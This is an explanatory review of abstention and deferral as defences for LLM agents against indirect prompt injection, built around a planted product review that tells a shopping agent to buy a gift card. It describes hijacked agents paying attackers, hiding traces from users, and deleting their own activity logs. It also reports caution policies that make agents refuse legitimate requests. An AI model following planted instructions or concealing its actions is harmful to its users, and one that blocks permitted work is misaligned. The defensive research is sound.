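# Abstention and deferral as defences for LLM agents against prompt injection

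## What are prompt injection, abstention and deferral?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An attacker places text where the model will read it, worded so that the model follows it as an instruction. The harm depends on what the software can do. A chatbot that follows a planted instruction gives a bad answer, but an agent, which is an LLM connected to tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment form, can spend the user's money or send out the user's files. Developers have several defences, all of them partial. In one family of defences, when the next action looks uncertain or risky, the agent either withholds it and says so (abstention) or passes the decision to a person and waits (deferral).

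### The agent loop

A web agent operates websites. *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides such systems into three parts: perception, which collects what is on the screen; a "brain", which is the LLM that chooses what to do; and action, which carries out the clicks and typing. These parts run in a loop, in which the agent reads a page, chooses an action, takes it, and reads the resulting page.

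*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks the loop into finer steps. The agent receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request. It may fetch documents from a database, and it may reason in writing about what to do next. It then writes a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its parameters, and the surrounding software executes the call. The result goes into the agent's context, the running text from which the model produces its next step, and the cycle repeats.

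Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a kettle for under 40 dollars. The agent searches a shop, opens the page for a 34-dollar kettle, reads the description and reviews, adds the kettle to the basket and pays with the user's saved card. Commercial products already work like this. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser, which views pages, clicks and types inside the user's own browser.

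The model's only input is that context, which it receives as a single stream of text. Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary programs take different inputs through separate interfaces. An agent's software puts markers between the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page, but the markers are only more text in the same stream.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 for security professionals who he thought were drawing the wrong lesson from the resemblance between the two attacks. In SQL injection, a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can fix this properly by passing the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the input can never run as a command. An LLM has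 no equivalent separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens so far. Training a model to favour instructions over page content makes attacks harder, as does marking the page content as data, but David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. He prefers to think of an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with privileges that somebody without those privileges can trick into using them.

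### What the attacker controls

Now suppose one of the kettle's reviews ends by telling AI assistants to buy a gift card before checking out and send the code to a given address. The address belongs to a stranger, who lacks the agent's access to the user's card.

The attacker here wrote one review. He did not write the user's request or the system prompt, and he does not control the model or the shop. This is the usual threat model for *indirect* prompt injection, in which the attacker writes some of the content that the agent will read but does not control the user's request or the model. It excludes direct injection, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules, and supply-chain attacks such as poisoned training data.

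Product reviews come up often in this research because anyone can write one and a shopping agent has good reason to read them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) considers a tool that summarises reviews, where a planted review could promote one product or discredit another. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), the attacker appends text to a review to keep a shopping agent from buying the right product. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) includes a scenario in which a review poses as a safety alert about a contaminated batch to make the agent post hazard claims in a review of its own. Those claims harm the seller, and the user may never notice.

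Studies differ in how much they let the attacker know. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Contestants saw the whole conversation up to the point of injection and knew exactly which action they had to provoke. They succeeded 8,648 times, with rates from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A real attacker posting a review knows far less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. OpenAI's tests of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found rates of a similar order of magnitude. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time in August 2026, against about 0.05% for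 direct ones. A success rate of a few percent per attempt is still a concern, because posting a review costs almost nothing and an attacker can try many times.

Injections that try to make agents send money also exist outside the laboratory. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports two sets of findings from April. The security company Forcepoint found a web page containing a fully specified PayPal transaction, with step-by-step instructions for agents that can make payments. Google scanned an archive of the public web and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. This relative increase alone doesn't establish how common such pages are, and neither company found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by July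 the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

### Ways to respond

An agent that has just read the gift-card line, and does not simply obey it, can do several things.

| Response | In the kettle case | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the injection and finish | The agent treats the line as review text and buys the kettle | Neither |
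| Refuse one step | The agent declines to buy the gift card, says so, and buys the kettle | Abstention |
| Quit the task | The agent reports a problem and buys nothing | Abstention |
| Ask a clarifying question | The agent asks whether the user wants a gift card as well | Deferral |
| Request approval | The agent prepares the order and waits for a yes before paying | Deferral |
| Hand over control | The agent leaves the checkout page to the user, who decides and clicks | Deferral |

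An agent that ignores the injection and one that refuses a single step both order one kettle and no gift card, but they differ in what the user finds out. Dziemian and colleagues stress that users tend to see only an agent's final message, and their contestants had to both provoke the harmful action and keep any trace of it out of that message. An agent that refuses openly at least gives its user a reason to distrust the page.

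*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, defines abstention to include telling the user. For tasks that change something, it checks whether the agent made the critical tool call and whether its closing message refuses or asks for clarification. An agent fails if it halts halfway without explanation, or if it makes the call while expressing doubts. The paper uses "post-hoc abstention" for a particularly bad case, in which the agent does something irreversible and only then announces that it should not go ahead. In one of the paper's examples, an agent cancels a flight before finding out that no suitable replacement exists. Sending the gift-card code and then warning the user about a suspicious review would be the same failure.

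Usage varies between authors. Liu and colleagues count a clarifying question as abstention, although under the definitions here it is deferral, because the user makes the decision. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, study only quitting, where the agent withdraws from a situation in which it lacks confidence. The "informed abstention" of Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, is mostly deferral. It blocks the next tool call without ending the task, and what happens next depends on what is missing:

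- If the user left out a detail that the tool requires, the agent asks for that detail.
- If the agent cannot confirm some fact about the current state of things, it runs one limited check, and hands over to a person if the check settles nothing.
- If the action would commit the user to something that the user has not clearly approved, the agent states the consequences and asks for explicit approval.

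The gift card falls under the last of these because the user never authorised it. Nothing is missing from the order, and there is nothing to look up.

An agent asks a clarifying question to find out what the user wants. A request for approval can look similar on the screen, but there the user accepts or rejects a specific action that the agent is ready to take. These requests usually come from a standing rule about state-changing actions (those that alter something outside the agent, such as a purchase, a message or a deletion). ChatGPT's agent, for instance, pauses for confirmation before completing a purchase, according to OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025). Such a rule also applies to the 34-dollar kettle, which the user did ask for, so it interrupts the user even when there is no attack.

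Either kind of request can repeat the attacker's false claims to the user. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), on the company's first browser agent, shows an email with instructions for the agent to take a survey. The agent stopped and asked the user whether to proceed, which OpenAI presents as a successful mitigation. But it described the email as coming "from you", with a survey "that you requested me to complete", so the user had to decide with a false account of where the request came from.

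Much of this vocabulary comes from work on honest mistakes. The triggers in Liu and colleagues' benchmark include missing parameters, conflicting evidence and broken tools. Bonagiri and colleagues use ToolEmu, a simulated tool environment that excludes adversarial intent, as Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian note. But the attacker who wrote the gift-card review can rewrite it until it works, so good results on ambiguous requests do not necessarily carry over to prompt injection.

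### Stopping compared with removing the text

Another defence is to delete the injected line from the review before the model reads it. The agent then sees an ordinary page and buys the kettle, without having to decide whether to stop. Abstention and deferral leave the text in place and intervene when the agent is about to act.

Removal is attractive because the task can continue, but the filter has to recognise the attack from its wording. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can rephrase without limit. A defence that stops the agent based on its proposed action doesn't need to recognise the wording, because a gift card the user never asked for is suspicious however the review is phrased. Filters can also remove material that the agent needs. Wang and colleagues found that many defences look effective on existing benchmarks because they suppress what the agent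 reads during a task, but do badly on tasks that depend on that material. If the user had asked for a *well-reviewed* kettle, for example, the agent would have needed the reviews.

The same detector can serve either approach, because designers can decide separately whether the system cuts the flagged text or halts the run after an alarm. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes classification models that screen web content before it reaches the agent.

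### Where the decision to stop sits

The agent itself can decide whether to refuse or ask, using the same model that picks its next click. The model can be trained to do this or instructed to in its prompt. Bonagiri and colleagues used a prompt with explicit instructions to quit. This takes little effort, and the agent has more information about the task than any other component. But it has also just read the review, and an attacker who plants a request for a gift card there could add that the user has already approved one.

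The decision to abstain or defer can sit in a guard model, a separate model that inspects what the agent reads or proposes to do and can halt it. OpenAI describes one in Operator, a monitor that watched the screen and paused the run when it suspected an injection. A guard has only one job, and its developers can update it without retraining the agent. But a guard that reads the page also reads the attacker's text, which might fool it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test environment for prompt injection, avoids using an LLM to grade runs for a similar reason, since an injection good enough to fool the agent might also fool the grader.

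The safeguard can also sit in ordinary software around the tools. A few lines of code can hold every payment until the user confirms it, whatever the model outputs. The code never interprets the review, so the review's wording cannot affect it. David C wants designers to concentrate on such safeguards, and Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian likewise want policy, rather than the model's reading of the request, to determine which actions count as high-impact. However, someone has to write the rule in advance, and a rule about payments will not detect that the agent chose a worse kettle because a review told it to.

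### The basic measures

Researchers use three measures to test these defences. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker reaches his goal. Benign completion is the share of tasks that the agent completes when no attack is present. Completion under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task without the attacker reaching his goal. Debenedetti and colleagues report all three as "targeted attack success rate", "benign utility" and "utility under attack", and compute them over 97 user tasks and 629 pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal.

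In the kettle case, a run that buys the kettle and also sends the gift card raises the ASR and adds nothing to completion under attack. A run in which the agent quits adds to neither. An agent that quit at the first sight of any review would therefore have a perfect ASR and would never buy a kettle, which is why the ASR alone says little about a defence that works by stopping. (A run that ends with the agent waiting for an answer is harder to score.)

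*Kairos* (2026), which presents a defence enforced at the boundary between the agent and the outside system, shows that defences with a low ASR can differ widely in how many tasks they complete. On AgentDojo, the defence cut the ASR from 47.0% to 2.7%, while benign completion stayed close to that of the undefended agent (85.1% against 82.7%). On a second benchmark, two rival defences reached similarly low attack success but completed only 0.6% and 5.8% of tasks under attack, compared with 37.1% for *Kairos* and 55.5% with no defence. This measure counts every user task completed during an attack, whether or not the attacker also succeeded, so the undefended agent's 55.5% may include runs in which the attack succeeded too.

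## When is it worth stopping or asking?

Machine learning researchers faced a version of this question long before there were agents. A program that reads handwritten characters will be unable to identify some of them, so its designers must decide when it should give no answer. Chow studied that choice in 1957, and the field that grew out of his work is now called selective prediction, or classification with a reject option.

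### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and giving no answer has a loss of *r*, somewhere in between. If the classifier answers with its most likely label, its expected loss is the probability that this label is wrong, so it should answer only when that probability is below *r*. This is Chow's rule, and applying it requires knowing only whether the probability is below *r*, not its exact value. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), *r* is 0.2, so the classifier answers whenever its top label has a probability above 0.8, whether the exact figure is 0.88 or 0.96. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states a version of the rule in which *r* can vary from one input to the next. Agents need this flexibility, because skipping a link inconveniences the user much less than abandoning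 a half-finished booking.

To apply the rule to an agent, let *p* be the chance that its next action serves an injection. Let *B* be the benefit of the action if it is legitimate, and *L* the loss if it is hijacked. Acting is then worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* on average, while stopping is worth 0, so the agent should act when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*).

Suppose the user would pay 1 dollar to have someone else buy the kettle, and a hijack through the review would cost them a 99-dollar gift card. The agent should go ahead with the purchase only if the chance of a hijack is below 1/100, because a hijack costs the user 99 times what the errand is worth. This is Chow's rule with *r* = 0.01.

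### Risk and coverage

Designers often don't know *B* and *L*, or want to compare two systems before choosing values for them. In these cases, they usually use a risk-coverage curve. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that makes a prediction and one that determines whether to accept it. Coverage is the share of inputs whose predictions are accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among those predictions.

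For an agent, coverage would be the share of proposed actions that go ahead, and selective risk the share of those allowed actions that are hijacked. If 20 of 1,000 proposed actions are hijacked and the system halts none, coverage is 100% and the risk is 2%. If it halts the 50 riskiest-looking actions and these include 15 of the 20, coverage falls to 95% and the risk to about 0.5%. If it halts 300 and catches 19, coverage is 70% and the risk is about 0.14%. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the curve, and a better estimate of *p* lowers it.

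*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a trade-off between risk and coverage. One is to fix the highest tolerable risk and maximise coverage, and the other is to fix the lowest tolerable coverage and minimise risk. A bank would probably start with the risk limit, while a company selling a shopping assistant might be tempted to start with coverage.

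In their long survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out that the curve leaves out the harm of abstaining partway through a task, when some of the work is done and some of it cannot be undone. The calculation above has the same flaw because it gives stopping a value of zero. If the agent has already cancelled the user's old order and then stops before placing the new one, stopping can leave the user worse off.

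### Adding the option to ask

An agent can also ask the user before acting. Let *c* be the value lost by interrupting the user and *m* the chance that the user approves a hijacked action. If the user always approves legitimate actions, asking is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pmL* − *c*. Compared with acting without asking, this reduces the expected loss from hijacked actions from *pL* to *pmL* but subtracts *c* every time.

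Asking beats acting when *p* is above *c*/(*L*(1 − *m*)), and it beats stopping when *p* is below (*B* − *c*)/(*B* + *mL*). Put the interruption at 10 cents, so that *B* = 1, *L* = 99 and *c* = 0.1:

| Chance that the user approves a hijacked action (*m*) | Act if *p* is below | Ask if *p* is between | Stop if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% and 90% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.11% and 8.3% | 8.3% |
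| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% and 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.9 | 1% | never | 1% |

If the user catches every hijack, the agent should ask at almost any level of risk, up to a limit of 90%. If the user misses one hijack in ten, that limit falls to about 8%. If the user misses half (*m* = 0.5), the agent should act without asking when the risk is below about 0.2%, ask when it is between 0.2% and about 1.8%, and stop when it is higher. At *p* = 1%, acting and stopping are both worth exactly nothing, while asking a user who catches half of all hijacks is worth about 40 cents. Asking a user who catches only a tenth of them is worth slightly less than nothing, and no other level of risk makes asking that user worthwhile. In general, asking is worthwhile at some level of risk only if *c* is less than (1 − *m*)*BL*/(*B* + *L*). With these stakes, *m* must be below about 0.9.

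The idea that a system should account for its supervisor's mistakes comes from work on "learning to defer". *Predict Responsibly* (2017) introduced the term and argued that the choice to reject should depend on the expertise and weaknesses of the person who decides next, as well as on the model's confidence. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) trains a classifier together with a rejector that chooses between the classifier and the expert, so the system can learn where the expert is reliable. A shopper would probably notice a gift card in the basket but would probably miss one changed digit in a bank account number. Because *m* differs between these two actions, it could make sense to ask about the first and refuse the second.

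The value of *m* depends on people and the screens they see, so only tests on people can measure it. It also depends on what the agent tells them. Operator raised *m* when it reported that the user had requested the survey in the malicious email.

### How well can agents estimate the risk?

This section has so far treated *p* as known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities. Later work found that his rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are significantly wrong.

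The calculation above comes out right on average only if the agent's risk estimates are calibrated, meaning that stated risks match observed frequencies. To be useful, the estimates must also separate risky actions from safe ones. If 2% of an agent's actions are hijacked and it rates every action at 2%, it is perfectly calibrated, but at *m* = 0.5 it will never buy anything.

Researchers measure calibration and separation with different metrics. They measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and observed success rate across bins, giving fuller bins more weight. They measure separation with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

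There are three common ways to get a number out of an LLM:

- Ask the model to state its confidence.
- Read the probabilities it assigned to its own tokens, on the theory that a hesitant model spreads probability over many alternatives.
- Run it several times and check whether the answers agree.

Agreement is harder to judge for actions than for sentences. "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, but Lin and colleagues observe that whether two clicks are equivalent depends on their consequences for the task.

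Agents' stated confidence tends to be far too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. Estimates were best calibrated when the review prompt asked agents to look for bugs. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence in all three prompting methods it compared. It suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have already committed to, and it recommends using confidence scores only for ranking unless they are recalibrated.

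Models' stated confidence is weak even as a ranking. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. They also found that the models were overconfident late in long runs, which averaging over all steps hid.

Training can make an agent somewhat better at predicting its own failure. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, for stating confidences that matched how its attempts turned out. Before training, its AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.58 in three simulated environments, close to guessing. After training on recorded runs, it was between 0.68 and 0.85, with the best result on WebShop, a mock shopping site. After live training in one of the other environments, the agent's ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

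Some of the improvement reflects position in the episode. A predictor given only the step number and the length of the output scored 0.79 to 0.86, beating the trained agent in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed the influence of both, the trained confidence still scored 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained one fell to about 0.5, so training did add something beyond these two cues. But the agent had mostly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail. It still had difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task. That skill matters more for prompt injection, since the task is the same harmless kettle purchase whether or not someone has tampered with the reviews.

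Before training in the same experiments, token probabilities predicted success better than stated confidence did. After training, they scored below 0.5 in two environments because the model had become most certain on the steps that failed. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) proposes using the token probabilities of the entire run, whereas earlier methods used only the final action.

The broadest comparison of signals is *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026), which studied code generation without agents. It tested 17 measures, including token probabilities, agreement between samples and ratings by another model. The best measure for each pairing of a model with a benchmark scored between 0.60 and 0.70, and no one measure was best for all pairings. Recalibration brought the scores into line with observed frequencies, but they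 still predicted little better than guessing the average pass rate every time, much like the agent that rates everything at 2%. All four models were small (7 to 8 billion parameters), so larger ones might do better.

Multiplying the confidence of each step does not reliably give the confidence of a multi-step run, as Lin and colleagues show with a coin. Suppose an agent takes two steps, and each succeeds exactly when a single coin flip lands heads. A confidence of 1/2 is right for each step, and the product is 1/4, but the run succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds on tails, the correct confidences and their product stay the same, but the run never succeeds. An injection that stays in the agent's context creates this kind of dependence, since it can affect every later step. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian make a related objection to applying selective prediction to agents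 unchanged, because it was developed for single decisions, whereas an agent at its tenth step is relying on nine earlier ones, some of them irreversible.

Another problem is that all these numbers estimate the chance that the agent will fail at its task, whereas *p* is the chance that its action serves somebody else. An agent that has accepted the gift-card instruction may be certain, and correct, that it can buy a gift card.

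### When the attacker writes the evidence

Even if researchers solved all of this and produced an estimate of *p* that was perfectly calibrated on millions of ordinary browsing sessions, it would guarantee very little against an attacker.

Calibrated risk estimates are correct only on average, over some population of inputs. Among actions rated at 0.1%, one in a thousand is hijacked, and the agent rightly lets them all through. An attacker who learns what text caused that hijack can post it on a thousand pages, and the estimator will rate each resulting action at 0.1% even though all of them are hijacked. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about classifiers in general. If a classifier makes even one error, an attacker can find and repeat it, so no error rate measured on ordinary data will hold under attack.

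The attacker also writes part of the estimator's input. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a hijack after reading a page are the prior odds multiplied by how often the page's text appears on attack pages, divided by how often it appears on honest pages. Suppose that in last year's data the phrase "the account holder has confirmed this order" appeared on 1% of honest pages and 0.1% of attack pages. An estimator trained on that data divides the odds by ten when it sees the phrase. If *p* was 1% beforehand, it falls to about 0.1%, and an agent that would have asked the user goes ahead and pays. Attackers notice and put the phrase on every page they write. It now appears on 100% of attack pages and 1% of honest pages, so it should *multiply* the odds by a hundred. The true risk is then about 50%, and the agent should have stopped.

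Image recognition faced a similar problem some years ago, when researchers found that tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it. Labelling such pictures correctly proved very hard, so many groups tried only to detect them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten of these detectors and bypassed them all. Some failed even against attackers who didn't know which detector was in use.

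### Formal results on rejecting hostile inputs

Theorists have since worked out when an option to reject helps against an attacker. It depends heavily on what the attacker may change and what the defender can see.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a reason for the failures in image recognition. He assumes an attacker who can change an input by at most a distance ε. A robust detector labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either labels it correctly or rejects it. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is just as robust at distance ε/2.

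The construction first runs the detector on the altered input. If the detector rejects it, the construction searches all inputs within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and outputs the detector's label for that input. The search must succeed, because the original input lies within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of the original, so the detector's label for it is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect some number of errors can correct half as many.

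The search is far too slow to run, so the theorem is mainly useful for checking whether a detector's claimed results are plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any in existence. One paper claimed 75% accuracy for its detector at a given distance. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at half that distance, where the best real classifier managed 30%. The main cause of the implausible claims was that most of the papers had tested their detectors only on a fixed set of attacks and assumed the results would hold for all attacks.

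The robust classifier corresponds to an agent that completes the user's task whatever the review contains, and the robust detector to an agent that either completes the task or stops. The theorem does not transfer directly to agents, because its proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr says the theorem doesn't cover even stickers placed on an image, because they lack such a distance. Counting changed characters would give one between web pages, but someone writing a review isn't limited to a few characters. If nobody can build an agent that reliably ignores injections, the theorem is still a reason to be suspicious of a claim to recognise them all from the same text.

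Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, reach a compatible result for binary classification. Making the classifier more robust worsens its performance on ordinary inputs, no matter how the designer chooses the region in which it abstains.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) obtain a more favourable result in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*. Their attacker can push an input's internal representation in the network any distance, but only in a random direction. A classifier that must always answer has to label every point, so at least one class occupies no more than half the space, and an attacker who pushes members of that class far enough succeeds nearly half the time. The classifier can instead answer only when the input lies within some distance τ of a known training example,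 and say "don't know" everywhere else. A random push will then almost certainly end in the empty space between examples. If *r* is now the distance to the nearest example of another class, the chance of an error is at most the number of training examples times (a constant × τ/*r*) to the power *n* − 1, where *n* is the number of dimensions. This bound is tiny when τ is well below *r* and *n* is large. Lowering τ shrinks it further but causes more false stops.

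This reasoning relies on two assumptions, that the classes are well separated and that the direction is random. An attacker who writes a review chooses the direction, and with enough attempts he can look for wording that makes the gift card resemble an ordinary purchase. The design principle is still attractive because an agent that acts only when an action closely resembles known legitimate ones leaves an attacker a smaller target than one that acts unless the action resembles a known attack.

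Goldwasser and colleagues place no limits on what the attacker may submit. The learner first trains a classifier on *n* labelled examples. The attacker, who knows everything about the classifier, then replaces any number of *n* new inputs with anything. The learner sees the whole unlabelled batch before deciding which inputs to reject. Its algorithm looks for another classifier that agrees with the first on the training data but disagrees with it on much of the batch, rejects the inputs on which they disagree, and repeats until no such classifier remains. With high probability, both the share of errors in the batch and the share of untampered inputs that it rejects stay below roughly √((2*d*/*n*) log₂ 2*n*). Here *d* is the VC dimension, which measures how rich the family of possible classifiers is by the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way.

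Seeing the whole batch defeats repetition, because a thousand copies of one odd review stand out together even if each looks innocent alone. A browser company that sees the pages visited by millions of agents could use this, but a single agent about to buy a kettle cannot wait for the rest of the batch. The theorem also assumes that the correct answer depends only on the input and follows some rule in the family, which is a strong assumption for a question like "does this purchase serve the user?". The bound is also loose at the levels that matter here. Even for a very simple family with *d* = 10, bringing it down to 1% takes about 4.6 million labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones. A better algorithm would not help much, because Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some families no learner can do better than a constant times √(*d*/*n*).

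Agents decide on one action at a time, and Yu and Blanchard (2026) study this sequential setting in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*. Over *T* rounds, an attacker may insert any number of inputs. The learner faces no penalty for abstaining on those, but abstaining on a genuine input counts as a false stop. After each round, the learner is told the correct answer. Even for some very simple families of rules, and for any α between 0 and 1, there is an attacker who forces either at least *T*^α/32 mistakes or at least *T*^(1−α)/2 false stops. Over a million rounds, a learner that wants to keep its expected mistakes below about one must risk about 15,800 false stops.

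That attacker fixes his inputs in advance. Against an attacker who adapts to the learner's behaviour, Yu and Blanchard can guarantee that mistakes and false stops both become rare as a share of all rounds only for families with extra structure, such as straight-line boundaries. The general case is open. Their learner also always finds out afterwards whether it was right (or, in a variant, only when it chose to answer). Agents lack this advantage, since if a hijacked agent leaves the gift card out of its closing message, nobody may find out.

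In all of these models, the defender decides by examining an input that the attacker may have shaped. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose pauses that do not depend on the model's confidence, so a purchase that needs the user's approval still needs it after a review lowers the estimated risk to 0.1%.

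## Does prompting or training an agent to be cautious block injections?

Developers can make an agent more cautious by adding instructions to its system prompt or by training its model on examples of attacks. In tests, this sometimes makes attacks succeed far less often, but it often blocks legitimate work too. The protection can also depend on where the injection appears and how the attacker phrases it.

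### Warnings and rules in the prompt

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, tested caution prompts on coding agents. The agent had to repair a failing test in a small to-do application. The attacker controlled the application's server, as a malicious colleague on another team might, and put instructions in the error messages it returned. Fu and colleagues call this direct injection because a running program sends the text, but it is indirect under the definitions here because the text reaches the agent through a tool's output. The ten attacks included instructions to send out a login key, to install an untrusted package and to repeat a pointless repair 100 times.

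Fu and colleagues then tried two additions to the system prompt. One was a general warning that test failures and tool outputs might contain unsafe instructions and that the agent should reject harmful requests. The other was a detailed policy that prohibited specific operations, such as reading secrets, changing permissions and deleting logs, regardless of any justification in an error message. To measure false stops, they paired each attack with a legitimate request that arrived through the same error messages and used the same or a related operation. For example, they paired an instruction to delete the records of the agent's own activity with a request to delete stale files from a cache. They tested each model 15 times on every attack and every legitimate request.

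| Addition to the prompt | Model | Attack success | Legitimate requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Python version of the application) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | – |
| None (Python version of the application) | GPT-5.4-mini | 84.7% | – |
| General warning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% | 100% |
| General warning | GPT-5.4-mini | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| Detailed policy | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 60.7% |
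| Detailed policy | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3% | 20.7% |

The warning did almost nothing for Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5.4-mini, most of the improvement came from two attacks, the repeated repair and the untrusted package. The model also refused to install the legitimate package in all 15 runs.

The policy worked much better for Sonnet 4.5 than for GPT-5.4-mini. Sonnet completed legitimate requests ten times as often as malicious ones, while GPT-5.4-mini completed them less than twice as often, so its lower attack success came mostly from completing fewer requests of both kinds. For two operations, GPT-5.4-mini completed the malicious request more often than the legitimate one. It deleted its activity records in 53.3% of attacked runs but never deleted the stale cache files, and it made the malicious permission change in 60.0% of runs but the legitimate one in 13.3%.

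These losses arise because the policy names operations, and whether an operation is legitimate depends on who asked for it and why. A rule against buying gift cards would stop the attack in the kettle review, but it would also stop a user who wants to send a gift card. The repeated repair was an exception, because no legitimate task requires an agent to repeat a failed step 100 times to follow an instruction in an error message. Under the policy, both models blocked every such attack and completed every legitimate repair.

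Under the earlier stakes, a legitimate action gains 1 dollar and a hijacked one loses 99 dollars. If a share *p* of these requests comes from an attacker, the average request is worth (1 − *p*) times the completion rate, minus 99*p* times the ASR. For Sonnet 4.5, the policy beats both the warning and a blanket refusal when *p* is between about 0.4% and 9%. For GPT-5.4-mini, the range is only 1.2% to 1.8%. The warning is best below the range, and refusing every request of this kind is best above it.

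The legitimate requests were designed to resemble attacks, so the policy would probably make the agent fail fewer legitimate tasks in ordinary work. Nobody was available to answer questions during a run, so an agent that paused to ask whether it should add a new login key would presumably have failed the legitimate task, even though asking would be sensible.

An attacker who knows the rules can also write an injection that gets past them. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, built a concert website with an assistant that answers questions by fetching web addresses. Their refusal rules listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse any others, but no code enforced the list. Direct attacks typed into the chat worked against five of seven models without the rules and against none with them.

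The indirect attack was a planted concert review that claimed the list had changed. GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI, followed the review in 5 of 10 trials without the rules and in none with them. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B followed it in 6 of 10 trials without the rules and in all 10 with them. The other five models never followed it.

The Llama result doesn't show that the rules helped the attacker, because Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian changed the injection at the same time, adding text to the review to get round the rules. Ten trials are also few, and these ran one after another in a single conversation. Even with independent trials, a difference as large as Llama's would appear by chance about 9% of the time. Still, a written rule failed ten times out of ten once the attacker addressed it. The rules may have held against the direct attacks partly because nobody optimised those attacks.

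### How developers train a model to resist

Training changes the model's parameters instead of its instructions. Developers further train a finished model on examples in which outside text contains an injection. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) describe two such methods, StruQ and SecAlign, and test how they affect agents.

StruQ uses tags to separate the instruction from outside data, so that the model can learn to follow only the instruction. It trains the model on 50,000 pairs of benign and attacked examples and gives the instruction's tokens double weight.

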